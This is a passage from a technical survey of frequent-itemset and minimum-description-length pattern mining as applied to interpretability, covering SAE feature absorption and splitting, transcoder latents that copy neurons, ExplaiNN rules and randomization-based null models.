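It can't be negative, so s is at most 2. The support must therefore be exactly 2, and a program can leave the set out without losing information. A set is non-derivable if a gap remains between the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

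Each added item at least halves this gap, so large sets soon become derivable. According to *Summarization Techniques for Pattern Collections in Data Mining*, a non-derivable set can have at most log₂(n) items in a table of n rows, or 19 latents for a million tokens. The method also handles the irregular start marker much better. Once a set's support equals one of its limits, all of its supersets are derivable. Here this happens at sets of three, which leaves 64 single latents, 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, or 43,744 sets in total.

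On a census dataset with 32,562 rows, Calders and Goethals found 990,097 frequent sets at a minimum support of 0.1%, of which 162,821 were non-derivable. In many cases, finding the non-derivable sets and then calculating the rest was faster than counting all the frequent sets. But the non-derivable sets are still too many to read. Borgelt notes that stronger compression usually makes the supports of the omitted sets harder to recover.

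None of these methods checks whether a pattern is interesting. {Bread, milk} is closed, maximal at a minimum support of three, and non-derivable, even though the two items occur together slightly less often than they would by chance.

### Self-sufficient itemsets

Webb's self-sufficient itemsets must pass three stricter tests, which Hämäläinen and Webb illustrate with medical examples.

A set is productive if, however we divide it into two parts, the parts occur together significantly more often than they would if they were independent. The set {male, prostate cancer, name containing a G} is not productive in an imaginary group of 10,000 people where half are men, 200 of the men have prostate cancer, and a fifth of people have a G in their name, regardless of sex or cancer. Forty people have all three properties, which is the number we would expect if having a G in the name were independent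 of being a man with prostate cancer.

| Division | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| {male} and {cancer, G} | 20 | 40 |
| {cancer} and {male, G} | 20 | 40 |
| {G} and {male, cancer} | 40 | 40 |

Two of the divisions suggest a strong association, but the last shows that the letter G adds nothing, so the set fails. The smaller set {male, prostate cancer} passes.

The non-redundancy test removes {female, pregnant, oedema} (oedema is swelling caused by fluid). Everyone in the data who is pregnant is also female, so {female, pregnant} has the same support as {pregnant}. Anything associated with pregnancy is therefore also associated with the pair, and {pregnant, oedema} already includes the association with oedema. The test keeps {female, pregnant} itself because it only looks for equal support among an itemset's smaller subsets.

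A set can pass both tests and still be a fragment of a larger pattern. Suppose D occurs exactly when A, B and C all occur. {A, D} then looks like a genuine association. To be independently productive, it must remain productive after we remove the rows that contain both B and C, the rest of the larger pattern. D never occurs in the remaining rows, so we drop {A, D} and keep the full set {A, B, C, D}.

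These tests take a lot of computation, since a set of 20 items can be divided into two parts in 524,287 ways. *Efficient Discovery of the Most Interesting Associations* (Webb and Vreeken, 2014) presented the first efficient algorithm for finding such sets. The algorithm skips parts of the search by using limits on how valuable and statistically significant a set could be, and checks for independent productivity at the end.

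For SAE latents, the productivity test should remove sets that include an unrelated dense latent, which plays the role of the letter G. The non-redundancy test should help with hierarchies. If a latent for the word "short" always fired alongside one for words starting with S, every pattern containing the "short" latent would have a copy that also included the S latent. The test would remove the copies and keep the pair that shows the hierarchy. In practice, the two latents often don't fire together.

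### Feature splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with one latent for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l. They don't consider this a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to identify.

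Splitting makes patterns harder to find. An itemset requires all of its items to be present, whereas a split feature is present when any one of its latents fires. Suppose a punctuation latent fires with some other latent on 3,000 tokens. If it splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, those tokens might divide into 1,500, 1,200 and 300. A support threshold of 2,000 would then remove all three patterns. An itemset search would not recombine these latents, because they rarely fire on the same token, so a researcher would have to merge their columns first. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the lost general category may be the one that matters for the model's behavior.

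In feature absorption, a general latent remains but doesn't fire on some inputs that fit its pattern. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S but didn't fire on "short". A second latent, for variants of the word "short", fired instead.

They checked whether the "short" latent also represented "starts with S", as the main S latent did. When the model had to name a word's first letter, ablating the "short" latent affected its answer far more than ablating any other latent. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent had only a small component in that direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. When they removed this component and repeated the ablation, the effect nearly vanished.

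Absorption occurs because it makes the code sparser. Suppose a general feature is present on 25% of tokens and a specific feature on 5%, always together with the general one. Each has a strength of 1. If each latent tracks its own feature, their activations add up to

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 per token

The SAE can instead add the general direction to the specific latent's decoder and turn the general latent off on those tokens. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the total falls to 0.25. Training penalizes that total, so it favors absorption. TopK autoencoders have no such penalty, but absorption helps them too because it frees one of their k places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues saw absorption in both kinds of SAE in small simulations with known features. They also found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common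 in wider and sparser dictionaries.

### What absorption does to the counts

In a table of 100,000 tokens with these frequencies, absorption turns a perfect positive rule into mutual exclusion.

| | Each latent tracks its feature | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the general latent | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens with the specific latent | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Tokens with both | 5,000 | 0 |
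| Expected if independent | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| Confidence of specific → general | 1 | 0 |
| Lift | 4 | 0 |

A search for positive associations would miss the pair at any support threshold. A program that reads the table row by row and counts only the pairs it finds wouldn't create an entry for it.

A search for negative dependence can find the pair by calculating how often any two latents would fire together by chance, then listing those that do so far less often. For this pair, the expected count is 1,000 joint firings and the actual count is zero. But rare latents seldom fire together anyway. If all 32,768 latents in the earlier example were equally common and fired independently, with 64 active per token, roughly 12 million of the 537 million pairs would never fire together in a million tokens. In ten million tokens, we would expect no such pairs. Specific latents need more data than the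 average. If one fires once in 20,000 tokens and its general latent once in 20, we would need eight million tokens to expect 20 joint firings by chance.

Many pairs also exclude each other for ordinary reasons. A token can't be both a comma and a period, and Korean text rarely contains English words. Comparing decoder directions is a further check, because an absorbing latent's direction contains part of the general latent's direction. In the example, their cosine similarity is 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Latents split from a common parent can pass this check too, so someone still has to examine the texts and run ablations.

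Even so, a search for negative dependence could complement the existing measure of absorption. Chanin and colleagues look for tokens that a probe classifies correctly but the main latents miss, then use ablation to check whether another latent has taken over their role. Their method requires a known, labeled property, such as a word's first letter. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token. A search for negative dependence needs no labels and works at any layer, although it would only produce candidate cases of absorption.

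Absorption can also be partial. In another simulation, Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary.

| General feature | Specific feature | General latent's activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | absent | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | present | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | present | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | present | 0.00 |

If every value above zero counts as a firing, the two latents fire together in two of the three cases where both features are present, but with a threshold of 0.3 they never do. The same pair can therefore look positively associated or mutually exclusive depending on the threshold chosen before the search, which comparing the counts at several thresholds would reveal. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the original measure to partial absorption and to cases where several latents share the absorbed feature.

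Mutual exclusion can also arise between features that aren't hierarchically related. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes feature composition, in which an SAE learns a "red triangle" latent instead of representing red and triangle separately. If the separate latents exist but don't activate on red triangles, a search for {red, triangle} finds nothing, because the SAE already represents the pattern as a single item.

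### When training recovers the features

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that an SAE training method can recover all the true features of data that follow their statistical model. The model treats each activation vector as a sum of a few features, such as "muddy footprint" and "broken window" in a sentence that leads to the word "burglary". Their method adjusts each latent's bias during training to control how often the latent fires.

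The guarantee applies only if no two features occur together too often, though training might still succeed when they do. A specific feature that always appears with a general one is an extreme case of co-occurrence, so the strongest rules that pattern mining finds among features involve the features an SAE is least certain to recover.

If the dictionary is too small, a single latent may have to cover two related features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) tested this with a general feature and a specific one that was present 20% of the time the general one was. The only latent learned a mixture of the two, with the specific feature contributing about a quarter as much as the general one. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't fix this, and pattern mining can't either, because the table has only one column for both features.

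*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for a different problem, in which a shared direction such as "fruit" replaces the latents for apple, banana and pear. Suppose k of the specific features are present, each with strength α. Representing only the shared direction leaves an error of α²k but requires one active latent instead of k. If each active latent costs λ, the shared direction is cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

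With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two features and about 0.31 for five. The SAE drops these features at a lower penalty when more of them occur together. Searching for negative dependence wouldn't help here, because the specific latents don't exist.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts that small SAEs learn one latent for a whole family of features. Medium ones should learn a latent for each combination of general and specific feature, and lose the general latent. Large enough ones should learn the general and specific features separately. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in dictionaries of about 65,000 latents than in those of about 16,000, which seems to contradict this. Both could be right if those dictionaries are still in the medium range, but then it isn't clear how large a dictionary would need to be to learn the features separately.

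Other work changes the training instead. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to SAEs optimizing sparsity separately for each sample, with nothing to make them represent a feature consistently across samples. Adding a consistency term substantially reduced both problems without worsening reconstruction. *Tree SAE* is meant to learn the hierarchy directly. Co-occurrence counts would be another simple test of these methods. If a method works, the confidence of specific → general should rise from near 0 towards 1, and the non-redundancy test can then remove the extra patterns.

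### What counts as a duplicate

Researchers can also remove redundancy from the dictionary itself by merging similar latents before the search. Which latents they merge depends on how they measure similarity. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare latents by their decoder directions, their activations across inputs, or their effects on the model's output. They prove that, even when an SAE reconstructs its input perfectly, two latents can have identical decoder directions yet never fire together, or have unrelated directions yet always fire together in fixed proportion.

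Splitting can produce latents of the first kind. In Suvorikova and colleagues' idealized model, a latent splits into several that keep its direction but divide its inputs among them. A filter based on decoder direction would merge them all, while one based on co-occurrence would keep them all. Merging the capital and lowercase L latents restores a general "starts with L" feature but loses the distinction between upper and lower case, which matters if the model is predicting capital letters.

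Comparing activations can also fail to connect a general latent with its more specific versions in a larger dictionary. In the same model, the similarity between the general latent and a specific one is the square root of the share of the general latent's energy (its average squared activation) that the specific one takes over. A latent that takes over 20% has a similarity of only 0.45. With a cutoff of 0.7, a match requires at least 49%, so at most two specific latents can match.

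Similar descriptions aren't a safe reason to delete a latent either. Anthropic's two similar "green" features affected different answers, and the apparent second Tuesday latent in GPT-2 Small wasn't specific to Tuesday. It would be safer to group similar latents for reading but keep their columns separate until ablations on several kinds of prompt show that they do the same thing. Even then, a latent that seems redundant might serve as a backup.

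### Transcoder latents that duplicate neurons

Some latents duplicate parts of the language model rather than one another. This is easiest to see with transcoders, which learn to predict the output of an MLP layer (the kind that contains neurons) from its input. Each transcoder latent detects a particular direction in the input and adds a particular direction to the output, and each neuron in the original layer works in approximately the same way.

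Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for latents whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, the share of such latents in the dictionary ranged from 5.9% in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest, but they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of all latent firings in those two models. They were far rarer in early layers.

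On average, these copies fire more than ten times as often as other latents, so a minimum support threshold would strongly favor them. A search of a late layer might then mostly return patterns among the original neurons. In one transcoder with about 262,000 latents, most matched neurons had around two copies, usually one for positive activations and one for negative. A neuron can't be both positive and negative on the same token, so these two copies may be another kind of pair that rarely fires together.

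The copies seem to be the most faithful part of the transcoder. On their own, they matched the layer's response to small changes in its input about as well as the full transcoder did, while the remaining latents barely matched it. They also account for most of the latents that reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder with a different random seed. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the contributions of latents that copy arithmetic neurons cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Deleting the copies from the table as duplicates would remove some of the latents most important to the model's behavior, unless the neurons replaced them in the table.

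Replacing the latents with neurons would lose information too. A latent that copies a neuron typically fires only about a third as often as the neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons have fairly clear meanings when they fire most strongly but respond to a wider mix of things when they fire more weakly. A latent that fires in only some of the cases where its neuron does may isolate one meaning.

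The latents that don't copy neurons can also capture something useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the best latent and the best neuron for each phrase fired most strongly on that phrase. The best latent did for 75.6% of the phrases, while the best neuron did for almost none. In another test, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". It used three neurons that each respond to several unrelated things, while the transcoder had latents specifically for red, which combined two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the model represents such features. But a filter that kept only neurons and their copies would remove the red latents before anyone could test them.

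## Choosing a small set of patterns by compression

The redundancy filters described so far compare a pattern with its subsets and supersets. They don't check whether two overlapping patterns describe the same rows. For example, suppose each of the start-of-text marker's 64 latents fails to fire on a different text. A closed-itemset filter then keeps every combination of them, even though it would be enough to say that these latents almost always fire together.

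Vreeken, van Leeuwen and Siebes (2010), in *KRIMP*, trace the pattern explosion to accepting each pattern without regard to the others already accepted. They score the whole set instead, using the minimum description length (MDL) principle. For a table D, the best set of patterns M is the one that minimizes

L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the patterns, and L(D | M) is the number needed to write down the table using the patterns as shorthand. A pattern belongs in the set only if using it shortens the table by more bits than the pattern takes to describe. Once one pattern accounts for some rows, a second pattern for the same rows saves few additional bits, usually fewer than its description takes.

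### Krimp

Krimp, an algorithm by Vreeken and colleagues, gives each itemset a code that is shorter the more often the itemset is used. An itemset that accounts for a share p of all code uses gets a code of −log₂ p bits.

The example has eight rows. Five contain A, B and C, one contains A and B, one contains only A, and one contains only B. If both {A, B, C} and {A, B} have codes, every row needs one code. The code for {A, B, C} is 0.68 bits long and the others are 3 bits each, so the data take 12.4 bits. The list of codes brings the total to 33 bits. Dropping {A, B} increases the data's length to 12.9 bits, because one row needs two codes, but it shortens the list and the total falls to 26 bits. Krimp therefore keeps {A, B, C} and drops {A, B}.

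The algorithm starts with single items and tries the frequent itemsets one at a time, most frequent first. It keeps an itemset if the total shrinks, then checks whether any earlier choices have become unnecessary. On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms, it reduced 5.6 billion frequent itemsets to 442 in under four hours. *Slim*, a later paper by Smets and Vreeken, searches for good itemsets directly in the data instead of listing all the candidates first.

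Krimp choosing a pattern doesn't prove that the pattern is real. Vreeken and colleagues shuffled three datasets by swapping items between rows, which preserves how many items each row has and how common each item is. On the Nursery dataset, Krimp chose 260 itemsets from the real data and an average of 849 from the shuffled versions. But the real data compressed better, to 45.5% of its length under single-item codes, compared with 77.5% for the shuffled data.

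### Rules between layers of a neural network

*What's in the Box?* (Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken, 2021) applied the same principle to neural networks. Its algorithm, ExplaiNN, looks for rules X → Y, where X is a group of neurons in one layer and Y is a group in another. The rule means that the neurons in Y are usually active when those in X are.

Each row of the table is one image shown to the network, and its items are the neurons with activations above zero in the two layers. For the output layer, the items are class labels such as "pug". Fischer and colleagues begin with rules from the labels to the last hidden layer. They then use the groups of neurons on the right-hand sides of those rules as the left-hand sides of new rules to the layer before, and repeat this back through the network.

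The code length is easiest to follow with one neuron on each side. In a table of 100 images, X is active in 40, Y in 40, and both in 38. We have already sent someone the column for X and now want to send the column for Y. There are C(100, 40) ways to choose 40 rows out of 100, so without a rule this takes

log₂ C(100, 40) ≈ 93.5 bits

With the rule X → Y, we first send which 38 of X's 40 rows also contain Y, then which other two rows contain Y. ExplaiNN codes those two as a choice from all 100 rows:

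log₂ C(40, 38) + log₂ C(100, 2) ≈ 9.6 + 12.3 = 21.9 bits

The saving is about 72 bits, from which we have to subtract the bits needed to encode the rule itself. The rule's encoding consists of the size of each group, the names of the neurons and a small term for the number of rows where the rule holds. If X and Y are the only neurons in the table, the rule takes about 8 bits. With 2,000 equally active neurons, each name takes 11 bits instead of one, so the rule takes about 28.

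| Images with both active | Bits for Y without the rule | Bits for Y with the rule | Worth 8 bits? | Worth 28 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 93.5 | 21.9 | yes | yes |
| 28 | 93.5 | 82.3 | yes | no |
| 25 | 93.5 | 93.0 | no | no |
| 16 (expected by chance) | 93.5 | 111.9 | no | no |

A rule takes more bits to encode when more neurons could have been in it, which gives some protection against coincidences in a large search. The code is also conservative in small tables. 25 images with both X and Y would be more than three standard deviations above the 16 expected if X and Y were independent, but the rule would still take more bits to encode than it saves.

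The same arithmetic handles rare latents, for which lift can be misleading. The earlier pair with a lift of a million occurred once in a million rows. If the rows are tokens with 64 active latents in each of two layers, a rule linking two such latents would save 20 bits, but encoding the rule would take about 58 because rare items have long codes. If both latents fired on the same three tokens and nowhere else, the rule would be barely worth including. ExplaiNN's score can therefore exclude a single coincidence without a minimum support, and still admit patterns far rarer than any practical support threshold would allow.

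Larger groups show why scoring the whole set of rules removes repetition. Suppose X is linked to five neurons that are all active in the same 38 of its 40 images. Each is also active in two other images. Five separate rules would shorten the encoding of the five columns from 467 bits to 109. One rule with all five neurons on the right would shorten it to 71, because it specifies the 38 images only once. If another neuron Z is active in the same 40 images as X, adding a second rule from Z would make the total longer, because the rule takes bits to encode and covers no activity that the first rule doesn't already cover.

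### Allowing for missing neurons

Activations are noisy, and a strict rule fails on a row if one neuron is inactive. ExplaiNN therefore allows a rule to apply when at least l of the neurons on the left are active, and to hold when at least k of those on the right are. The encoding includes corrections for the neurons the rule got wrong, so the receiver can still rebuild the table exactly. The algorithm looks for the l and k that give the shortest total encoding.

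Setting l to 1 turns the left side into a list of alternatives. Fischer and colleagues needed this for class labels, since an image has only one label and a rule requiring both "pug" and "Pekinese" would never apply. It could also help with SAE latents, since a rule can list as alternatives the split latents for commas, periods and question marks, or a general latent and the specific one that absorbs part of its role. For the start-of-text marker's latents, a rule would only need to allow one missing latent.

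The price is an enormous search. Two layers of just 10 neurons allow up to about 100 million rules once we count the choices of l and k, and any subset of those rules is a possible answer. ExplaiNN uses a greedy procedure:

1. For each neuron y on the right, list the neurons x on the left for which x → y has a confidence above a chosen threshold, in descending order.
2. Try the first neuron on the list as the left side, then the first two, the first three and so on, with every possible l. Keep the version that saves the most bits, if any does.
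3. Merge pairs of rules whose left sides differ by no more than a chosen number of neurons, as long as the total gets shorter.
4. Stop when no merge helps.

Nothing guarantees that the result is the shortest description, or close to it. The two thresholds also leave the user some of the discretion that MDL was supposed to remove, although Fischer and colleagues present them as ways to save time.

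### What ExplaiNN found in image networks

Fischer and colleagues first planted rules in artificial tables of 10,000 rows. Each rule had up to five items on each side, appeared in 2–8% of rows and had a confidence between 0.5 and 1. ExplaiNN recovered most of them with few errors when the tables contained between 10 and 500 rules. In tables with 100 rules, they also flipped up to 10% of all entries at random. At 10%, there was more noise than signal. They found ExplaiNN robust even when there was almost as much noise as signal.

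On real networks it returned between a few hundred and 3,000 rules. It took minutes on a small network for handwritten digits and up to six hours on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Reading 3,000 rules is still a lot of work, but Fischer and colleagues note that methods based on frequency or significance tests typically return millions, even for small datasets.

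One rule linked seven dog breeds, including the pug, Pekinese and Shih-Tzu, to five neurons in the last hidden layer of an ImageNet network called VGG-S. To see what the neurons respond to, Fischer and colleagues generated images that activate them strongly. The image for all five neurons together showed the flat face that these breeds share, while the images for single neurons showed little that was recognizable. Other rules distinguished neurons for huskies, neurons for malamutes and neurons for both. Great Danes had three rules, each matching dogs with a different coat, whereas the usual image generated for the whole class was an uninterpretable mixture.

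The chains of rules also exposed a possible flaw in the network. For a group of hunting dogs and other breeds, neurons in two successive layers responded to side views of animals, and filters in earlier layers detected legs at the bottom of the picture and a horizontal back. Side views are common in the training photographs, so Fischer and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting.

They then tested whether the rules pick out neurons that matter to the output. For each class, they zeroed the weights leading to it from the neurons that a rule linked to it. As a comparison, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen weights leading to the class. Zeroing the rule-linked weights reduced accuracy far more for every class, in most cases to zero. The network often predicted a related class instead, such as "spotted salamander" for a fire salamander or "dumbbell" for a barbell.

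This is good evidence that the rules find relevant neurons, but random weights are an easy baseline to beat. In the layer just before the output, a neuron that is usually active for a class will often have a large positive weight to that class. Choosing the neurons with the highest individual confidence might have worked as well. The test also zeroes all of a class's linked neurons at once, so it doesn't show that the neurons grouped in a rule work together. It covers only the rules linking the last hidden layer to the output, not those between hidden layers.

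Fischer and colleagues report that ExplaiNN scales to several thousand neurons. They left whole networks and attention-based models, the type used in today's language models, to future work. For two layers with J neurons on the right and I on the left, the worst-case running time of the merging step grows with J⁴ × I. Going from 2,000 to 32,768 entries per layer would multiply that worst-case time by about 1.2 million. The real increase might be much smaller because SAE latents fire so rarely, but this would need to be tested.

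### Activation rules for graph networks

Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024), in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, used a related score for graph neural networks, which classify objects represented as graphs, such as molecules. These networks compute a list of numbers for each node of the graph, here usually an atom. The method, INSIDE-GNN, looks for sets of entries in this list that are all positive on some atom, mainly in molecules that the network puts in one class.

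The score depends on what the user already knows. INSIDE-GNN starts from a background model that reproduces how often each entry is active and how many entries are active on each atom, but assumes nothing else. If the background model gives an activation a probability p, then observing it provides −log₂ p bits of information. A rule's score is

information / (0.6 × number of entries + 1)

with the molecules of the other class counting against it. After choosing the best rule, the algorithm sets the probability of every activation that the rule covers to 1. Those activations then carry no information, so a rule that repeats them scores poorly in the next round.

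This removes repetition much as MDL does, but the denominator penalizes long rules using a hand-picked weight instead of measuring the length of a real code. The score also doesn't determine how many rules to keep, so Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues set a minimum score and a maximum of ten rules per layer and class, which gave 20 to 60 rules for each of six networks. A decision tree given only the number of nodes in a graph that matched each rule could reproduce the network's decisions with 86–98% accuracy. In a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, some rules matched fragments of aromatic amines and nitro groups, which chemists already associate with toxicity.

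For the same network, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues used the rules to choose ten edges to remove from each molecule. This changed the network's decision in 60% of cases, compared with 40% for GNNExplainer, a popular alternative. But they picked the rule with the largest effect on each molecule, which favors their method. GNNExplainer did better in the reverse test, which keeps only the ten edges and ideally leaves the decision unchanged. The decision changed for 34% of molecules with GNNExplainer's edges and 44% with the edges chosen by the rules. A single rule often includes something the network needs but misses other things it uses.

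Scale is a worse problem here than for ExplaiNN. The networks had only 20 entries per layer, and the slowest search took 59 hours.

### Measuring SAEs in bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied MDL to the SAE itself. They treat it as a way of sending a model's activations to someone else. We send the decoder once, and then for each token we send which latents fire and how strongly. If L₀ latents fire out of a dictionary of D, and each value takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

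L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

A public SAE for GPT-2 has 25,000 latents, of which 65 are active per token. Sending the active latents takes 1,405 bits, with 7 bits for each value and the rest to identify which latents are active. Sending GPT-2's 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they seem to have multiplied two terms that their formula adds, and the formula gives about 2,006. The SAE's description is still the shortest of the three, but the comparison favors it because the SAE loses some information (it explains 93% of the variance), while Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the other two as exact.

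Under the formula, each active latent takes more bits to encode in a larger dictionary, with five extra bits when the dictionary grows from 32,768 latents to about a million. A token with 64 active latents takes 1,408 bits with the smaller dictionary, so the larger one would have to reconstruct the activations equally well with 52 active latents to match that total.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths to the same reconstruction error and compared the description lengths. The narrow SAEs had latents for small fragments or blurs, and the widest had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that several digits share.

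Description length can also show when an SAE should have a separate latent for a combination of features. Suppose red and triangle each occur in 10% of images, independently, so 1% contain a red triangle. The SAE can learn two latents, or three that never fire together: red only, triangle only and red triangle. Three latents are sparser, with an average of 0.19 active per image instead of 0.20. But recording which latents are on takes 0.954 bits per image with three and 0.938 with two, so description length favors two. If 8% of images contained both, three latents would take 0.685 bits, and description length would favor three.

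Hierarchies are harder. In the earlier table of 100,000 tokens, a general feature is present on 25% of tokens and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one.

| How the latents work | Bits to record which fire |
|---|---|
| Each latent tracks its own feature, coded separately | 109,800 |
| Absorption: the general latent is off when the specific one fires | 100,800 |
| Each tracks its own feature, and the code for the specific one covers only tokens where the general one fires | 99,200 |

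Ayonrinde and colleagues emphasize that the last option is always shorter than the second, and suggest building SAEs that use such a hierarchy. The benefit comes from changing the code to match the hierarchy, since absorption still scores best if we keep an ordinary SAE and only replace sparsity with description length.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science, credits this approach with solving unwanted feature splitting and the choice of dictionary width. That claim seems too strong, since the evidence consists of small calculations and one experiment on digits. The approach also requires training many SAEs and then comparing them, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model. The same paper leaves open how to ensure that the resulting features affect the model's behavior.

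*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) later used this measure to compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose entries are small blocks of two or more directions. Counting active entries would make the comparison unfair, since a block holds more information than an ordinary latent. On activations from DINOv3, an image model, the blocks gave shorter descriptions than an SAE at the same level of error, for every dictionary width and sparsity tested. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions.

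### Compression methods and language models

Nobody appears to have published a search for MDL rules among a language model's SAE latents. The closest studies each include part of what such a search would need.

Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, used Premise, an MDL pattern miner, to study how changing the prompt or model alters the text that language models write. They looked for sets of words that are systematically more common in one group of texts than in the other. They planted known differences to test several methods.

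Compression gave no advantage when the pattern was a single word. In a test on stories about doctors, the share of male doctors was 50% in one group and between 60% and 90% in the other. Simple word counting detected the difference at every level, while Premise, the compression method, missed it at 60%. At 80%, word counting succeeded with 10 stories per group, but Premise failed with 10 and succeeded with 50.

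The result was different for emails in which formal phrases of up to 10 words had informal replacements. Premise scored 0.37 on F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. The other methods that could handle the data, including word counting, scored 0. Premise is still far from solving this task, since it often found only part of a phrase. But the task resembles the search for groups of latents more closely than the doctor-story task does.

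*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses rules between SAE features to describe what attention heads in GPT-2 Small compute. The simplest rules are about words, for example "if 'Vancouver' appears earlier and the current word is 'speaks', promote 'English'". The paper ranks the rules by heuristics based on their size and on gradients, then measures how well a limited number of them predicts when an output feature is active. A description-length score could replace the fixed limit by adding rules only while each one saves more bits than it takes to encode.

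The Vancouver rule also shows a limit of using one token per row, because its two conditions fall on different tokens. *Seqret* (2025) presents an MDL method for event sequences that could suit such rules better. Its encoding records whether the expected events follow a rule's trigger, how long they take to begin and how large the gaps between them are. Each latent firing could be treated as an event, but with 64 firings at every token, the sequence would be much denser than a typical event log.

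### Whether a short code matches the computation

A short description of a network's activations doesn't have to follow the steps by which the network produces them. ExplaiNN's code can't determine the direction of a rule. In the example with 38 joint images, X → Y and Y → X save exactly the same number of bits. Fischer and colleagues search from the output backwards, so most of their rules point opposite to the order in which the network computes. A rule between two neurons can also save bits because both depend on a third, even if changing one doesn't affect the other.

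Very different descriptions can have nearly the same length. Vreeken and colleagues tested this by banning every itemset that Krimp had chosen and running it again. In this test, the mushroom data compressed to 24.7% of their baseline length in the first run and 25.0% in the second. The compressed lengths of the other four datasets rose by about half a percentage point or less. So the first list was one of several that describe the data almost equally well, and such a small difference in length is weak evidence that one of them reflects how the data arose.

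In the SAE example with the general and specific features, if each latent tracks its own feature, adding an ExplaiNN rule from the specific latent to the general one cuts the code from 109,800 bits to 100,800. This is the same length as under absorption, apart from the few bits for the rule itself. But ablating the general latent would have different effects in the two SAEs, because under absorption the specific latent also carries the general direction.

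*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) responds to this problem by compressing the network's parameters, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. The method splits the parameters into components, which are trained to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original parameters, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, which roughly means that it involves few directions and few layers. The first condition is stricter than matching the network's behavior, since different parameters can produce the same behavior.

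Even so, the method could find components that gave the right outputs by a different computation from the network's. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also trained the components to reproduce some of the network's internal activations. With these constraints, the method recovered the known mechanisms with small error in three toy networks, including one whose functions were spread across several layers. They had not yet scaled it to realistic models, and the improvements they list include reducing the computation it needs and its sensitivity to training settings.

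## Deciding what would appear by chance

A short list of patterns can still be a list of accidents. Krimp chose more itemsets from shuffled versions of the Nursery data than from the real data. To judge whether a pattern could be an accident, a researcher needs a null model, an explicit account of what the data would look like if the pattern were absent. The usual procedure is to generate B random datasets that fit the null model, measure the pattern in each, and count the number c in which it is at least as strong as in the real data. The p-value is then

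p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means the null model rarely produces a pattern this strong. The conclusion it supports depends on what the null model holds fixed, and Hämäläinen and Webb warn that different ways of shuffling the same table can give quite different results.

| What the researcher randomizes | What stays the same | Claim this can test |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent's column, separately | How often each latent fires | Two latents fire together more often than their frequencies imply |
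| The whole table, by swaps | Also how many latents fire in each row | They don't co-occur only because some rows contain many latents |
| The whole table, by swaps that preserve known patterns | Also the support of those patterns | A group of three latents adds something to its pairs |
| The labels of the texts | Every latent's firings | A group of latents fires more on, say, prompts that the model refuses |
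| The labels, within each kind of text | Also how common the label is in each kind | The link with refusals isn't due to the subject of the prompt |
| The model's weights | The architecture and the text | The latents reflect something the model learned |
| Part of the SAE | The model and the text | A good score reflects what the SAE learned |

### Swapping entries in the table

Shuffling each column separately breaks every link between latents. For a single pair, Fisher's exact test and the chi-square test give the p-value by formula, without any shuffling. But both the shuffle and the tests ignore how many latents each token activates. If some tokens activate 20 latents and others 200, nearly all of them will activate close to the average number after the shuffle. Two latents that fire mainly on tokens with many active latents can then look associated even if nothing else connects them.

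*Assessing Data Mining Results via Swap Randomization* (Gionis, Mannila and colleagues, 2006) keeps the row totals fixed as well. A swap exchanges two items between two rows, where one row has item A but not B and the other has B but not A.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
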